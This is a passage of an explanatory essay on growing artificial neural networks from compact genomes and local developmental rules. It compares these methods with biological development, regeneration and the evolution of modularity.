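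Nobody knows in detail what form the rules take. Mitchell and Cheney (2024), in *The Genomic Code*, reject the popular comparison with a blueprint, because parts of the genome don't correspond to parts of the body. They find a recipe closer, since a baker relies on chemistry that the recipe doesn't describe. They propose instead that the genome is like a generative model, such as a neural network that learns to compress pictures of horses into a few numbers and can then turn such numbers into new pictures. In this comparison, evolution compresses the information and development unpacks it, which fits the fact that most traits depend on many genes. But an embryo, unlike the neural network, has to build its own unpacking machinery as it grows. Mitchell and Cheney still list the "data format" of the genome among their open questions.

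Experiments have not settled the matter either. *Structural characteristics of local cortical networks wired by distance dependent connectivity rules* describes findings on local wiring in the cortex as varied and controversial. One difficulty is that a synapse is about a thousandth of a millimetre across, while a neuron's branches can extend for centimetres.

### A network that generates another network

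A rule as simple as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can wire a grid of any size, but that grid can't produce a specific behaviour such as spinning a web. Shuvaev and colleagues therefore tested whether a compact set of rules could generate an artificial network that performs a specific task well.

The method uses a large phenotype network to perform the task and a small genomic network to generate the large network's weights. Each unit in the large network has a binary tag whose digits represent the presence or absence of certain molecules on a neuron. For each connection, the genomic network takes the tags of the two units as input and outputs the weight between them. This method calculates each weight directly, while other models grow a network step by step.

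In the simplest test, the large network recognises handwritten digits. It has 784 inputs, one for each pixel, then 800 middle units and 10 outputs. Including an adjustable offset for each middle and output unit, that makes 636,010 adjustable numbers. Each tag has ten binary digits. A pixel's tag gives its row and column, and a middle unit's tag is just its number from 1 to 800. The genomic network therefore has 20 inputs, followed by layers of 30, 10 and 1 units, which takes

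(20 × 30 + 30) + (30 × 10 + 10) + (10 × 1 + 1) = 951

adjustable numbers. The large network has two grids of weights, and each has its own genomic network. A third, even smaller one generates the middle units' offsets. The total is 1,973 numbers, or 322 times fewer than in the network they produce.

Training alternates between the two levels:

1. Train the large network on the task for a short time, using 10,000 images.
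2. Train the genomic networks to output the weights that the large network now has, given the tags.
3. Replace the large network's weights with the ones that the genomic networks generate, and start again.

The genomic networks are too small to reproduce the trained weights exactly, so each round loses some detail. Over 500 rounds, the process moves towards weights that work well and follow a pattern simple enough for the genomic networks to produce.

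This failed at first in a deeper network, because untrained genomic networks generated weights so poor that the large network could not learn from them. Shuvaev and colleagues solved the problem by taking a share e^(−n/20) of each weight in round n from the previous training and the rest from the genomic network. The trained share falls to 37% by round 20 and below 1% by round 100.

The overall goal is to minimise

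J = E₀(G) + γH(G)

where G is the genome, meaning the numbers in the genomic networks. E₀(G) is the error of the large network before it has any training of its own, H(G) is the amount of information in the genome, and γ sets how heavily size counts against it. In practice, Shuvaev and colleagues choose a size for the genomic network and then make the error as low as they can.

The method could in theory scale to very large networks. Giving each of N units a unique tag takes log₂ N binary digits per tag, so the smallest possible genomic network grows only in proportion to log N. Each tag needs 10 digits for 1,024 units and would need 34 for the cortex's 10 billion neurons. Removing unneeded connections wouldn't shrink a wiring list enough to fit in a genome. Shuvaev and colleagues calculate that listing the cortex's connections, which are already sparse, would take about 260 terabytes. However,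 log N measures only the space needed to tell the neurons apart, and doesn't show that so small a genome could give 10 billion neurons useful wiring.

### What the generated networks could do

Shuvaev and colleagues measured accuracy on images not used in training. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small colour photographs in ten categories, such as cats and aeroplanes, so random guessing is 10% accurate on either task.

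| Task | Numbers in the large network | Compression | Accuracy before its own training | Accuracy with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,369,738 | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,369,738 | 361-fold | 56% | 89% |

The arrangement of the weights matters as well as their typical sizes. When Shuvaev and colleagues shuffled the generated weights for the digit task, accuracy fell to chance. The shuffled network still learned much faster than one with ordinary random weights, so part of what the genome passed on was a good range of values.

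The finished network performs well before further training only because earlier rounds trained on the same task. Its ability is innate in the sense that earlier generations did the learning. For digits, 500 rounds of 10,000 images came to 5 million image presentations, compared with about 1.2 million for ordinary training, which took about 20 passes through 60,000 images.

Compression gave the generated networks higher initial accuracy on CIFAR-10 but did not make them learn faster. From that starting point, they improved along the same curve as a network that had reached the same accuracy from random weights.

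The head start's effect on a new task depended on which layers were transferred. Shuvaev and colleagues took networks for CIFAR-10 and trained them to read house numbers in street photographs. Copying all the original weights cut the training needed from about 20 passes through the data to one. Generating them all from the genome, which contained 92 times fewer numbers, worked equally well. When only the first layer was transferred, the generated weights reached 50% accuracy after 3.2 passes, compared with 4.8 for the copied weights. But transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from random weights. Early layers detect simple features that are useful in many kinds of images, while the last layers are specific to the original categories.

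A digit-recognition network learned to recognise clothes slightly more slowly than a randomly initialised one. Compression can't produce general features if the original task never required them.

The method also worked on two video games. In one, compression of about 3,500-fold preserved almost all of the trained network's performance. Another test used a simulated cheetah rewarded for running forward. With ordinary training, the cheetah often learned odd ways of moving, such as tumbling on its head or sliding on its back, which earned about as much reward as running. With a genome 4.9 times smaller than the network, it learned only conventional gaits. When gravity rose by 50%, both versions did badly at first, but the compressed one recovered much faster because sliding and tumbling don't work as well under stronger gravity.

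This supports Zador's idea that a bottleneck favours general solutions, though the evidence is limited. The cheetah's network had just 6,092 weights, and the learning curves come from four training runs.

Shuvaev and colleagues do not present the method as a realistic model of evolution. It uses gradient descent for both learning and evolution. It also adjusts the genome to match trained weights, so each generation inherits what the previous one learned. Real genes don't allow this, but the researchers argue that the Baldwin effect can have a similar result over many generations. Each layer has its own genome, and people choose the architecture. The networks have at most a few million weights, compared with billions in a language model.

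### Other compact genomes

Barabási, Beynon and colleagues (2023), in *Complex computation from developmental priors*, avoid the inheritance of trained weights. They calculate the weights between two layers as

W = X O Yᵀ

Each row of X lists how strongly one input neuron expresses each of G genes, and Y does the same for the output neurons. O is a G × G table of how strongly each pair of genes promotes a connection. Gradient descent changes only these tables, and the model recomputes the weights from them.

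In a more compact version, each gene's activity fades with distance from a centre, much as the activity of Emx2 and Pax6 fades across the cortex. Three numbers per layer describe each gene, two for the position of its centre and one for its spread. With G genes and L layers, the genome has G(G + 3L) numbers, however many neurons there are. This version classified more than 80% of handwritten digits correctly with about 4,000-fold compression, compared with 79% at 1,038-fold for the genomic network.

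The biological details may not contribute much to performance. In networks with a hidden layer, an encoding that just combines random patterns did about as well with the same number of parameters. Recognising digits is easy enough that many kinds of short description are sufficient.

*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to memory. The network receives a series of zeros and ones and must report whether the last two digits contain an odd number of ones, then the last three, and so on up to the last N. It starts with one module of 20 to 80 neurons and adds a copy each time the task gets longer. The copies are identical inside, but the links between them differ. With 80 neurons per module, each link has 80 × 80 = 6,400 weights, so the 38 links needed for N = 40 have about 243,000 in total.

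A small network can generate all of these weights from three inputs: the sending neuron, the receiving neuron and the position of the module. The generating network's size barely changes as N grows, and it tends to reuse the same wiring across modules. The correlation between the links of different modules was 0.67 to 0.90, compared with 0.05 to 0.14 when Hamidi and colleagues trained the links directly.

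With fewer than 60 neurons per module, the generated networks also coped better with random changes to their weights. This may partly reflect larger weights, because both kinds of network received changes of the same absolute size even though their weights differ in scale. The small generating network was more sensitive to its own random starting values, and some runs took a while to begin learning. Hamidi and colleagues still use gradient descent, but they send the error directly back to the generating network, so the genome doesn't have to copy trained connections.

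### Leaving connections to chance

All these models produce the same network every time from the same genome, but real development is noisier. Nine-banded armadillos give birth to genetically identical quadruplets, which still differ because gene activity varies by chance early in development. In fruit flies, chance differences in brain wiring affect how individuals orient towards objects. *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability*, by Lachi, Huang and colleagues, gives both examples and builds chance into the genomic bottleneck.

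Their genome divides neurons into types and describes the connections between each pair of types with an average strength μ and a spread σ. Each weight from a neuron a of type i to a neuron b of type j is then a random draw:

W_ab ~ Normal(μ_ij, σ_ij²)

If two layers have 1,000 neurons each and 20 types per layer, 400 averages and 400 spreads take the place of a million weights.

On both digits and CIFAR-10, this random version performed better than the genomic network of Shuvaev and colleagues at high compression and worse at low compression. Training penalises very small spreads, so the model can't set a weight exactly even when the genome is large enough to specify it.

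Randomness also produced individuals with different strengths. Lachi and colleagues drew 100 controllers for a simulated four-legged robot from one genome. Some were good on rough ground and others on stairs, and performance on the two terrains was almost uncorrelated (0.065). In an unpredictable environment, such variety could help some members of a population survive.

For a simulated ant, the randomly drawn networks did better on average than a single network with every weight set to its average value. Lachi and colleagues take this as a sign that noise is useful in itself, but training rewarded the performance of random draws, so it didn't optimize the average network. A conventional network without noise did better than either. Even with no compression, the random networks earned only about 75% of the conventional network's reward on the ant and 45% on the cheetah.

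According to *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025), an earlier model by Stöckl, Lang and Maass (2022) used evolution strategies instead of gradient descent to adjust the probabilities of connections between cell types, and the resulting networks could control movement without learning. Selection-like methods can therefore find useful wiring rules, at least for small networks.

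Some indirect evidence comes from people. *Brain wiring economics, network organisation and population-level genomics* reports that genetic variants associated with higher cognitive ability were linked to more random and more efficient wiring in simulated brain networks. The effects were fairly small, and a simulation can't show that the randomness caused the higher ability.

### What the environment supplies

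Development relies on machinery already in the cell and on structure in the environment, which the bit count leaves out. The genome therefore does not have to describe the brain on its own. A short computer program can do complicated things by calling on a large library of existing code, and the environment may play a similar role for the genome. For example, if parents reliably show their children pictures of bears, genes that make children pay attention to what their parents show them would be enough to give nearly everyone a concept of a bear, even though no gene describes one.

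In terms of information theory, the shortest program that produces a brain given the surrounding world may be quite short, even if the shortest program that produces one from nothing is enormous. The 6.2 billion bits in a genome therefore mean that genes can select between at most 2 to the power of 6.2 billion different outcomes in the same surroundings, but they don't limit how complicated a brain can be.

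Mitchell and Cheney write that supporters of developmental systems theory go further, regarding the genome as one inherited resource among several, alongside the cell, the environment and sometimes culture. Mitchell and Cheney find this view too vague to build models from.

*Functional neuronal circuits emerge in the absence of developmental activity* (Barabási, Schuhknecht and Engert, 2024) tested how much the environment contributes to a reflex in young zebrafish. The fish turn and swim to follow a moving pattern, which keeps them in place in a stream. Fish raised in complete darkness turned the correct way 94.9% of the time, compared with 96.7% for normal fish. They did nearly as well on their first trial, so they had not learned the response during the test.

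Fish in darkness still have spontaneous brain activity, which could help to organise the brain's wiring. In a second experiment, from 36 hours after fertilisation until day six, while these circuits form, the team kept fish in an anaesthetic that blocks nerve impulses. Once the drug had washed out, the fish turned the correct way 75% to 90% of the time, and recordings showed neurons that responded normally to movement. The fish swam less than half as often as untreated ones, perhaps partly because their bodies had not developed normally.

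The wiring for this reflex therefore needs almost no information from sight or neural activity. The fish still had normal cells, water and temperature, so the experiment doesn't separate the genome from the rest of what an embryo inherits. The result also may not extend to mammals. In cats and monkeys, the visual cortex normally divides into columns for each eye through competition between signals from the two eyes.

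The environment can therefore account for some of the missing bits, but many of them may not need explaining. The 10¹⁵ bits specify one exact set of connections. If a great many sets work about equally well, as in the model of Lachi and colleagues, neither the genome nor the environment has to determine which one forms.

### Copying a language model's weights

A language model also starts from a short description. A few hundred lines of code can define and train the 12-layer model described earlier, and the training text corresponds to the environment. In principle, someone given only the code, the text and the random starting weights could recreate the model by repeating the training.

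That would require repeating the full training run each time, so developers copy the finished weights instead. At 16 bits each, 8 billion weights take up 16 gigabytes, about 20 times as much as the human genome. Each copy contains everything the original learned, including mistakes and useless details.

Zador pointed out the same contrast for image networks. Engineers adapting a trained network to a new task usually start with all or most of its connections, whereas an animal inherits only what fits in its genome. Fine-tuning a language model passes on its pretrained weights, while a new model trained from scratch inherits none. Neither practice compresses what a model has learned into a small set of rules. If such a bottleneck favours general solutions, as the cheetah experiment suggests, language models don't get that benefit from inheritance, though other features of their training may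 have a similar effect.

Copying also removes the variation that chance adds to development. Armadillo quadruplets differ despite having the same genes, but a thousand copies of a language model have exactly the same weights, so they all share any flaw in those weights.

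## Growing a network from local rules

The genomic networks of Shuvaev and colleagues calculate each connection in one step, from the tags of the two units it joins. An embryo builds its whole body, including its neural connections, in stages. Each cell responds to its own contents and to signals from nearby, and what the cells make at one stage sets the conditions for the next. Growth is slower than filling in a fixed layout, but it lets an organism correct errors because cells respond to their actual surroundings.

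### Embryos and worms that rebuild themselves

In the late nineteenth century, the embryologist Hans Driesch separated the first two cells of a sea urchin embryo. *Deciphering animal development through proteomics* recounts that each cell could form a complete organism of half the usual size, so neither cell held instructions for only half a body.

Frog embryos can recover from being cut in half at the blastula stage, when they are balls of many cells. *Embryonic regeneration by relocalization of the Spemann organizer during twinning in Xenopus* reports that blastulas cut in half along the midline became twins at least half the time. This cut left each half with tissue from both the back and the belly side.

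A frog embryo distinguishes back from belly by the level of signalling proteins called BMPs, which is low on the back side and high on the belly side. A group of cells on the back side, Spemann's organizer, releases proteins that block BMPs. One of them, chordin, also carries BMP molecules towards the belly. According to *ADMP controls the size of Spemann's organizer through a network of self-regulating expansion-restriction signals*, this helps the gradient fit embryos of different sizes. The organizer can also start a second body. Hans Spemann and Hilde Mangold produced conjoined twins in 1924 by transplanting it between salamander embryos, as De Robertis (2006) recounts in *Spemann's organizer and self-regulation in amphibian embryos*.

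The organizer also makes ADMP, a protein that acts much like a BMP. Reversade and De Robertis (2005), in *Regulation of ADMP and BMP2/4/7 at opposite embryonic poles*, found that the gene for ADMP becomes more active when BMP levels fall, so extra ADMP makes up for a shortage of BMPs from the belly side. Embryos with reduced levels of ADMP and three BMPs could no longer correct themselves, and cells throughout their outer layer began developing into nervous tissue. The same feedback works in intact embryos, so recovering from a cut doesn't seem to require a separate repair mechanism.

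This ability has limits. In most invertebrates, fish and amphibians, cells that researchers separate after the four-cell stage don't become twins, according to *The transcription factor Pitx2 positions the embryonic axis and regulates twinning*. By then, different cells have received different parts of the egg's unevenly distributed contents. A divided frog blastula probably avoids this problem because each half contains some of both sides. Birds and mammals can form twins at later stages. Armadillo quadruplets, for example, come from an embryo that splits when it already has many cells.

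Planarian flatworms can rebuild themselves throughout life, and even tiny scraps of tissue can regrow into complete, well-proportioned worms (Rink, 2012, *Stem cell systems and regeneration in planaria*). A planarian replaces its whole body within weeks, and it grows or shrinks with its food supply, keeping its proportions across up to a 50-fold range of size. All the new cells come from dividing cells called neoblasts. Wagner and Wang transplanted one neoblast into a worm given a lethal dose of radiation, and the neoblast's descendants gradually took over the dying body (National Geographic, *An entire flatworm regenerated from a single adult cell*). When the researchers cut the resulting worm in half, both halves regenerated.

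To regenerate a missing part, cells that can become any type must become the right type in the right place. *Muscle Cells Provide Instructions for Planarian Regeneration* distinguishes the potential to regenerate, which neoblasts have, from the information that guides regeneration, and traces some of that information to muscle. The worm's surviving tissues help specify the missing ones. Their signals influence both what neoblasts become and where their descendants go, as *Muscle functions as a connective tissue and source of extracellular matrix in planarians* explains.

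Canalization is the tendency of development to reach the same result despite mutations and disturbances. For example, a strip of tissue cut from the body of Hydra, a small freshwater animal, folds into an untidy ball, yet nearly all such strips grow into normal animals. The strips retain some organization from the original body. *Canalized Morphogenesis Driven by Inherited Tissue Asymmetries in Hydra Regeneration* reports that dyed patches of tissue from the head end of the strip mostly ended up nearer the new head.

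### A picture that grows back

Computer scientists have tried to reproduce this kind of growth with cellular automata, grids of cells that all follow the same rule and respond only to their neighbours. In a neural cellular automaton, the rule is a small neural network. In *Growing Neural Cellular Automata* (2020), Mordvintsev, Randazzo and colleagues trained such rules to grow small pictures, including a lizard, from a single cell.

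Each cell holds 16 numbers. Three set its colour, and a fourth, called alpha, determines whether it counts as alive. The other 12 have no preset meaning, and the rule can use them like chemical signals. One step of growth goes as follows:

1. Each cell measures how all 16 numbers change across its immediate neighbourhood, horizontally and vertically. With its own 16 numbers, that makes 48 inputs.
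2. The shared network turns the 48 inputs into 128 intermediate values, and those into 16 adjustments.
3. Each cell applies its adjustments with a probability of one half, so the cells don't depend on a common clock.
4. Any cell resets to zero if neither it nor a neighbour has an alpha above 0.1.

The rule has 48 × 128 + 128 × 16 = 8,192 weights, not counting offsets. Gradient descent adjusts them to reduce the difference between the picture on the grid after 64 to 96 steps and the target picture. The pictures measure about 40 by 40 cells, with four visible numbers per cell, or about 6,400 numbers. The rule is larger than the picture it produces, so unlike a genome, it doesn't compress what it produces.

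The first version could grow a picture but not maintain it. When Mordvintsev and colleagues ran it for more steps than they had used in training, some pictures died away and others grew without stopping. Training had evaluated the picture only during a short period, so nothing prevented the rule from ruining it later.

The remedy was to keep a pool of 1,024 grids and start each training round from grids left by earlier rounds, plus a fresh single cell. The rule then had to repair its own unfinished and faulty pictures, and it learned to keep them stable. Some rules could also partly regrow damaged areas. The lizard recovered well from cuts, but the training did not guarantee this, and other possible responses to damage included runaway growth, no response and self-destruction.

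The automaton regrew reliably only when it was damaged during training. Before each training round, Mordvintsev and colleagues erased a random circle from a few of the best pictures. The resulting rules recovered much more consistently, even from rectangular cuts that were not used in training. In a frog embryo, one feedback loop restores the signals that the rest of the body plan depends on, whereas the automaton's training scored only how the picture looked. Many rules can grow the same picture from a single cell but respond differently to damage.

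Mordvintsev and colleagues could also make the whole picture grow at an angle, without extra training, by rotating each cell's horizontal and vertical axes by that angle.

### Neurons that divide

*Neural networks grown and self-organized by noise* (2019) describes an algorithm that grows a neural network from a single computational cell. The algorithm first grows more cells, then wires them together using rules based on the developing visual system of mammals. This produces a pooling structure, a common component of image networks in which each unit summarises a patch of the layer below.

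Najarro, Sudhakaran and Risi (2023), in *Towards Self-Assembling Artificial Neural Networks through Neural Developmental Programs*, went further and grew whole networks to suit a task. Their neural developmental program consists of three small networks, and every neuron runs the same copy of them. Each neuron has a state, which is a list of numbers. Starting from a single neuron, the program repeats this cycle:

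1. Neurons pass their states to their neighbours, and one network updates each state. This continues for as many rounds as a signal needs to cross the whole network.
2. Another network reads each state and decides whether that neuron should add a new one. A new neuron connects to its parent and its parent's neighbours.
3. The remaining network sets the weight between each pair of neurons from their two states. An optional last step removes weak connections.

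After a fixed number of cycles, Najarro and colleagues test the grown network on the task. An evolution strategy uses the score to adjust the developmental program, and growth begins again from one neuron. Neurons exchange information only with neighbours, but the first step runs long enough for it to spread from any neuron to all the others, so the rule is less local than in an embryo.

One test was CartPole, a simulation in which a controller moves a cart to keep a pole upright for up to 500 time steps. A program with 162 adjustable numbers grew a network of 10 neurons and 33 connections in four cycles, and the network got the full score in all 100 trials. On Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, a program with 868 adjustable numbers grew a network of 16 neurons and 78 connections. That network averaged 116 points, short of the 200 needed to solve the task, and its scores varied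 widely between landings.

In both cases the program is larger than the network it grows, by a factor of 11 for Lunar Lander. A longer growth process could reverse this, since the program stays the same size however many neurons it produces. But more growth didn't always improve performance. In a second version, using gradient descent, the score on Lunar Lander rose from 24 with 13 neurons to 130 with 37, then fell to 110 with 77. Najarro and colleagues conclude that such a program needs to learn when to stop growing the network. Their program also grows the same network regardless of the signals the network receives, while the wiring of a mammal's brain depends partly on neural activity.

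These tests scored only the finished network, but an animal has to function while it grows. Fehrman, Morra and Naumann (2026) studied this in *Learning Time-Varying Connectomes for Stable Behavior Across Development*, using simulated swimmers that had to either follow a moving pattern, as young zebrafish do, or approach a light. In their model, neurons appear and move on a fixed schedule, so the network doesn't organise its own growth. The evolved part is a small generator that takes the positions of two neurons and outputs the weight between them.

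Generators evolved at only the youngest or the oldest age mostly failed at other ages. Fehrman and colleagues gave the generator the swimmer's age as an extra input and scored it at three, five or fifteen ages. Training at three ages was often sufficient for good behaviour at all 11 tested ages, even though the wiring changed substantially with age. On one of the two body layouts, all five runs with three training ages still followed the pattern reliably. The successful generators had both an age input and training at several ages, so the comparison doesn't separate the two effects. As with the damaged pictures, stability became dependable only when the researchers selected for it.

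### Growth combined with plasticity

All these networks keep their weights fixed after growing, whereas a brain continues to change. In *Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (April 2026), Medvid, Valenia and Glybovets tested whether plasticity, the ability to change with new experience, improves a grown network.

The genome has 54 numbers, which control how simulated chemicals spread from a single cell across a small grid and suppress one another. Local concentrations determine whether a cell divides or becomes a neuron, and axons then grow along the chemical gradients. Longer connections have smaller weights.

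Medvid and colleagues drew 50,000 genomes at random, and only 4.7% of the networks grown from them averaged at least 200 of the 500 points on CartPole. Of 11,810 randomly wired networks with the same numbers of neurons and connections as these successful ones, only 0.56% reached 200 points. Growth therefore made a working controller about 8.4 times as likely. The wiring may not explain all of this difference, because the random networks also had randomly chosen weights, while the grown networks had weights that depended on distance.

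After growth, plasticity changes each weight w between two neurons at every time step:

Δw = η × xᵢ × xⱼ − λ × w

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the activities of the two neurons, η is the learning rate and λ makes weights decay. With a positive η, neurons that are active together become more strongly connected, which is known as Hebbian learning. A negative η weakens those connections, and it worked better for most of the competent networks, perhaps because it prevents runaway growth in the weights.

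With the best η and λ for each network, plasticity raised the scores of 93% of networks that started between 350 and 450 points, and the group gained 61 points on average. Networks that started below 200 gained only about two points. Choosing settings by their scores exaggerates the benefit, but when Medvid and colleagues chose them on half of the trials and tested them on the other half, 74% to 92% of the benefit remained. Using the same η and λ for a whole group lost between 52% and 100% of the possible gain.

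Plasticity also helped networks adapt to sudden changes. In some trials, the pole became ten times heavier or gravity doubled at step 200. Turning plasticity on only at that step kept about two thirds of the benefit of having it on throughout, so much of the improvement came from adapting to the new conditions.

In experiments by Medvid and colleagues, evolving plasticity together with growth never beat evolving growth alone. They ran each approach 30 times per task. On CartPole, both reached a perfect score within two generations. On Acrobot, in which a controller swings up a two-part arm, both stopped improving at the same score. When the lower part of the arm doubled in mass during the trial, joint evolution scored slightly lower (0.775 against 0.786), a difference that could be due to chance. Joint evolution also took 10 generations to reach 0.75, while evolving growth alone took 3.

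Joint evolution produced sparser networks on CartPole, with a median of 277 connections, compared with 357 when the plasticity setting was fixed. Networks grown without plasticity had a median of 328, and the difference between 277 and 328 could be due to chance (p = 0.10). The results don't rule out a benefit from evolving plasticity, because CartPole was too easy to reveal one. Medvid and colleagues also acknowledge that evolution may have failed to discover useful plasticity within 200 generations on the changing Acrobot task.

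### Changing a network's size during gradient training

Growth doesn't have to start from a single cell. Engineers can also enlarge an ordinary network partway through training, ideally without disturbing what it already does. To widen a layer, they can split a neuron. If its output is h and it affects the next neuron through a weight w, they copy the neuron with all its incoming weights and give each copy an outgoing weight of w/2:

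(w/2) × h + (w/2) × h = w × h

The next neuron receives the same total as before. Exact copies would receive identical gradients and stay identical, so the method needs a little random noise to let them specialise. Deepening a transformer is also simple, because each layer adds its output to a running total. A new layer whose final weights are all zero adds nothing at first, and training can then make it useful.

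*FlowGenesis* (Kazanskii, 2026) surveys earlier methods for changing a network's structure. Net2Net enlarges a network while preserving its function. GradMax uses gradients to choose the starting weights of new neurons, and Firefly also grows a network progressively. Pruning removes neurons or connections that contribute little or duplicate others. RigL changes which connections exist but keeps their total number roughly constant.

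Kazanskii's own method, published in October 2026, both adds and removes neurons. Its signal is "representation flux", the change in a neuron's average activity h̄ from one batch of data to the next:

Φ = |h̄(this batch) − h̄(previous batch)|

A neuron whose flux stays above a threshold becomes eligible to split. One with persistently low flux and activity becomes eligible for removal. The method checks neurons after every 10,000 training examples and normally allows up to five splits and five removals each time. Since consecutive batches contain different examples, flux reflects random variation between batches as well as learning.

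Kazanskii applied this to a small recurrent network, whose neurons feed back into one another, and started it at very different sizes. The ranges below cover the averages for each starting size.

| Task | Neurons at the start | Neurons at the end | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothes) | 20 to 160 | 51 to 62 | 87% |
| CIFAR-10 (colour photographs) | 50 to 400 | 60 to 64 | 48% to 49% |
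| AG News (news topics) | 20 to 160 | 57 to 64 | 89% |

The final size hardly depends on the starting size, which resembles canalization. This requires both births and deaths. On the clothes task, networks without births shrank to between 13 and 19 neurons, and those without deaths ended with 121 to 282, depending on their starting size.

But the network's final size doesn't show how many neurons the task needs, because it seems to depend at least as much on the settings as on the task. Raising the birth threshold from 0.15 to 0.45 reduced the final size from about 155 neurons to 20, and the networks for all three tasks ended near 60 neurons even though the tasks differed in difficulty.

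The choice of which neurons to split or remove also mattered less than the method's theory suggests. Splitting the eligible neurons with the lowest flux worked about as well as splitting those with the highest. Shuffling the flux or activity values between neurons before pruning changed little. Splitting neurons entirely at random gave higher final accuracy (87.9% versus 87.0%), though with 141 neurons instead of 57.

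FlowGenesis also reduced the number of parameters when a network learned many tasks in sequence. Kazanskii divided 100 categories of photographs into 50 tasks and gave each task a new module. Freezing the older modules, rather than the growth method, protected the earlier tasks. Compared with modules fixed at 60 neurons, FlowGenesis used 34% fewer parameters (1.90 million against 2.89 million) with nearly the same accuracy (71.05% against 71.03%). By the last task, it used only about 19 neurons per module, so a fixed design with narrower modules might have saved as many parameters.

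The results are modest in absolute terms. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network that Shuvaev and colleagues trained reached 89% accuracy. FlowGenesis, which worked from flattened images and lacked the specialised layers that image networks use, stayed below 50%. Kazanskii leaves transformers to future work.

### The case for developmental principles in AI

In *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation for a New Design Paradigm*, Erden and Faltings (2025) think that AI should borrow the principles of development more than its details. They compare machine learning with the Modern Synthesis, the twentieth-century theory that combined natural selection with genetics. That theory explained how genes spread but largely ignored how they build bodies. In their view, machine learning has a similar gap, because it adjusts weights gradually without regard to internal structure.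 They think this is why networks lose old knowledge when they learn something new, and why people can't understand or modify a network's internal workings.

Erden and Faltings propose three remedies. One is regulation, the use of switches that turn existing processes on and off. Biologists have made fruit flies grow eyes in the wrong places by activating a gene there, so one small change can produce an entire structure. Erden and Faltings want learned connections to have such switches. If one kind of example pushes a weight towards +1 and another pushes it towards −1, gradient descent may settle near 0, which suits neither. A regulatory connection would allow a different value for each kind.

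Another is weak linkage, in which parts influence each other through simple signals and can therefore be recombined. The vertebrate eye, for instance, combined light-sensitive cells, a lens and neural circuits that had earlier uses. Parts of trained networks are harder to combine. If two networks each learn to detect an object and then move towards it, the detector from one may not work with the movement controller from the other, because training has matched the scale of the detector's signals to its original controller.

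Erden and Faltings last propose repeated variation and selection within the system. A growing brain overproduces synapses and then removes many of them, and the immune system multiplies the cells that recognise an infection. They see ordinary training as one round of this process, in which random initial weights supply the variation and gradient descent does the selecting. Training cannot generate new variation later without disturbing what the network has learned. They outline two learning systems that apply these ideas, one with regulatory connections and one that preserves old knowledge through local selection.

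Parts of this diagnosis fit current language models poorly. Expert routing already works somewhat like a regulatory switch, although engineers set the number of experts. One pretrained language model can also support many different skills, whereas Erden and Faltings say that a network's existing knowledge helps little with new tasks unless they are very similar to old ones. Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, attributes language models' versatility to the huge amount of text available for training all at once.

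Erden and Faltings don't recommend evolving a genome and growing a network from it. They note that the approach is resource-intensive and has not yet shown a clear advantage over a well-designed learning system.

### The problem of scale

The main weakness in the case for grown networks is that they are small. The grown controllers in these studies have between 10 neurons and a few hundred connections, and the largest FlowGenesis system has about two million parameters. Transformers with a fixed layout have billions of weights and handle a far wider range of tasks.

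Small experiments reveal two obstacles to scaling growth, though they don't prove that it can't scale. A developmental program that sets a weight for every pair of neurons must handle 100 pairs with 10 neurons and a trillion with a million neurons. Evolving the program requires further computation. Each of Medvid and colleagues' evolutionary runs required 10,050 evaluations, which is practical when an evaluation involves balancing a pole but not when it involves training a language model. Splitting neurons during gradient training avoids both problems, so it is probably the easier way to build large networks.

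A convincing test would compare grown and fixed networks trained on the same text, at several sizes and with equal computation, counting the computation used to find the growth rule. If the grown networks had lower error on unfamiliar text, and the gap stayed the same or widened with size, developers would have a reason to stop fixing the layout in advance. Growth could also be useful without lowering that error if a grown model could learn new tasks or recover from damage with less computation than a fixed one, while keeping its existing abilities. Either test should include a fixed network of the same final size and a network that adds neurons at random, since FlowGenesis reached its highest accuracy with random splitting.

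## How modules arise, and what damage does

Bodies and brains consist largely of parts that can change separately. A protein subunit often keeps its function when biologists fuse it to another protein, and altering certain genes can turn a fly's antennae into legs, as the forum post *Evolution of Modularity* notes. A system is modular when its parts have many connections inside them and few between them. *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* (2012) reviews evidence of modularity at scales from proteins and genes to organs and ecosystems.

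Modules should make a lineage more evolvable, meaning better at producing useful heritable variation, because a mutation can then improve a leg without also damaging the heart. But this benefit builds up over many generations, while selection acts on how well animals are doing now. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, point out that such indirect selection may be too weak to explain how common modules are. Simulated evolution also usually produces non-modular networks, even when the task splits neatly into parts, which makes the modules found in nature harder to explain.

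To compare networks, researchers use a number called Q. A program divides the nodes into groups and, for each group, takes the share of all connections that lie inside it and subtracts the share expected by chance:

Q = Σ [ l/L − (d/2L)² ]

Here L is the number of connections in the network, l is the number inside a group, and d is the number of connection ends attached to that group's nodes. The program searches for the division with the highest Q. For example, two triangles joined by a single line have seven connections, three inside each triangle, so Q = 2 × (3/7 − (7/14)²) ≈ 0.36. Putting all the nodes in one group gives Q = 0. Networks in which signals run one way need a slightly different chance term.

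### Goals that change but share parts

In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon proposed that modules evolve when goals change but keep the same sub-goals. An animal in a new habitat still has to digest food and avoid predators, only in different ways. They called these modularly varying goals and tested the idea on simulated logic circuits. Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008), in *Facilitated Variation*, describe the set-up in detail. Each circuit has four inputs and consists of NAND gates, which output "false" only when both of their inputs are true. A string of bits serves as the genome and specifies the wiring. Fitness is the share of the 16 possible input combinations for which the circuit gives the right answer. One goal was

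(x XOR y) OR (w XOR z)

where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. Every 20 generations the goal could switch to a version in which one XOR became EQ, which is true if the two inputs match. The runs lasted 100,000 generations.

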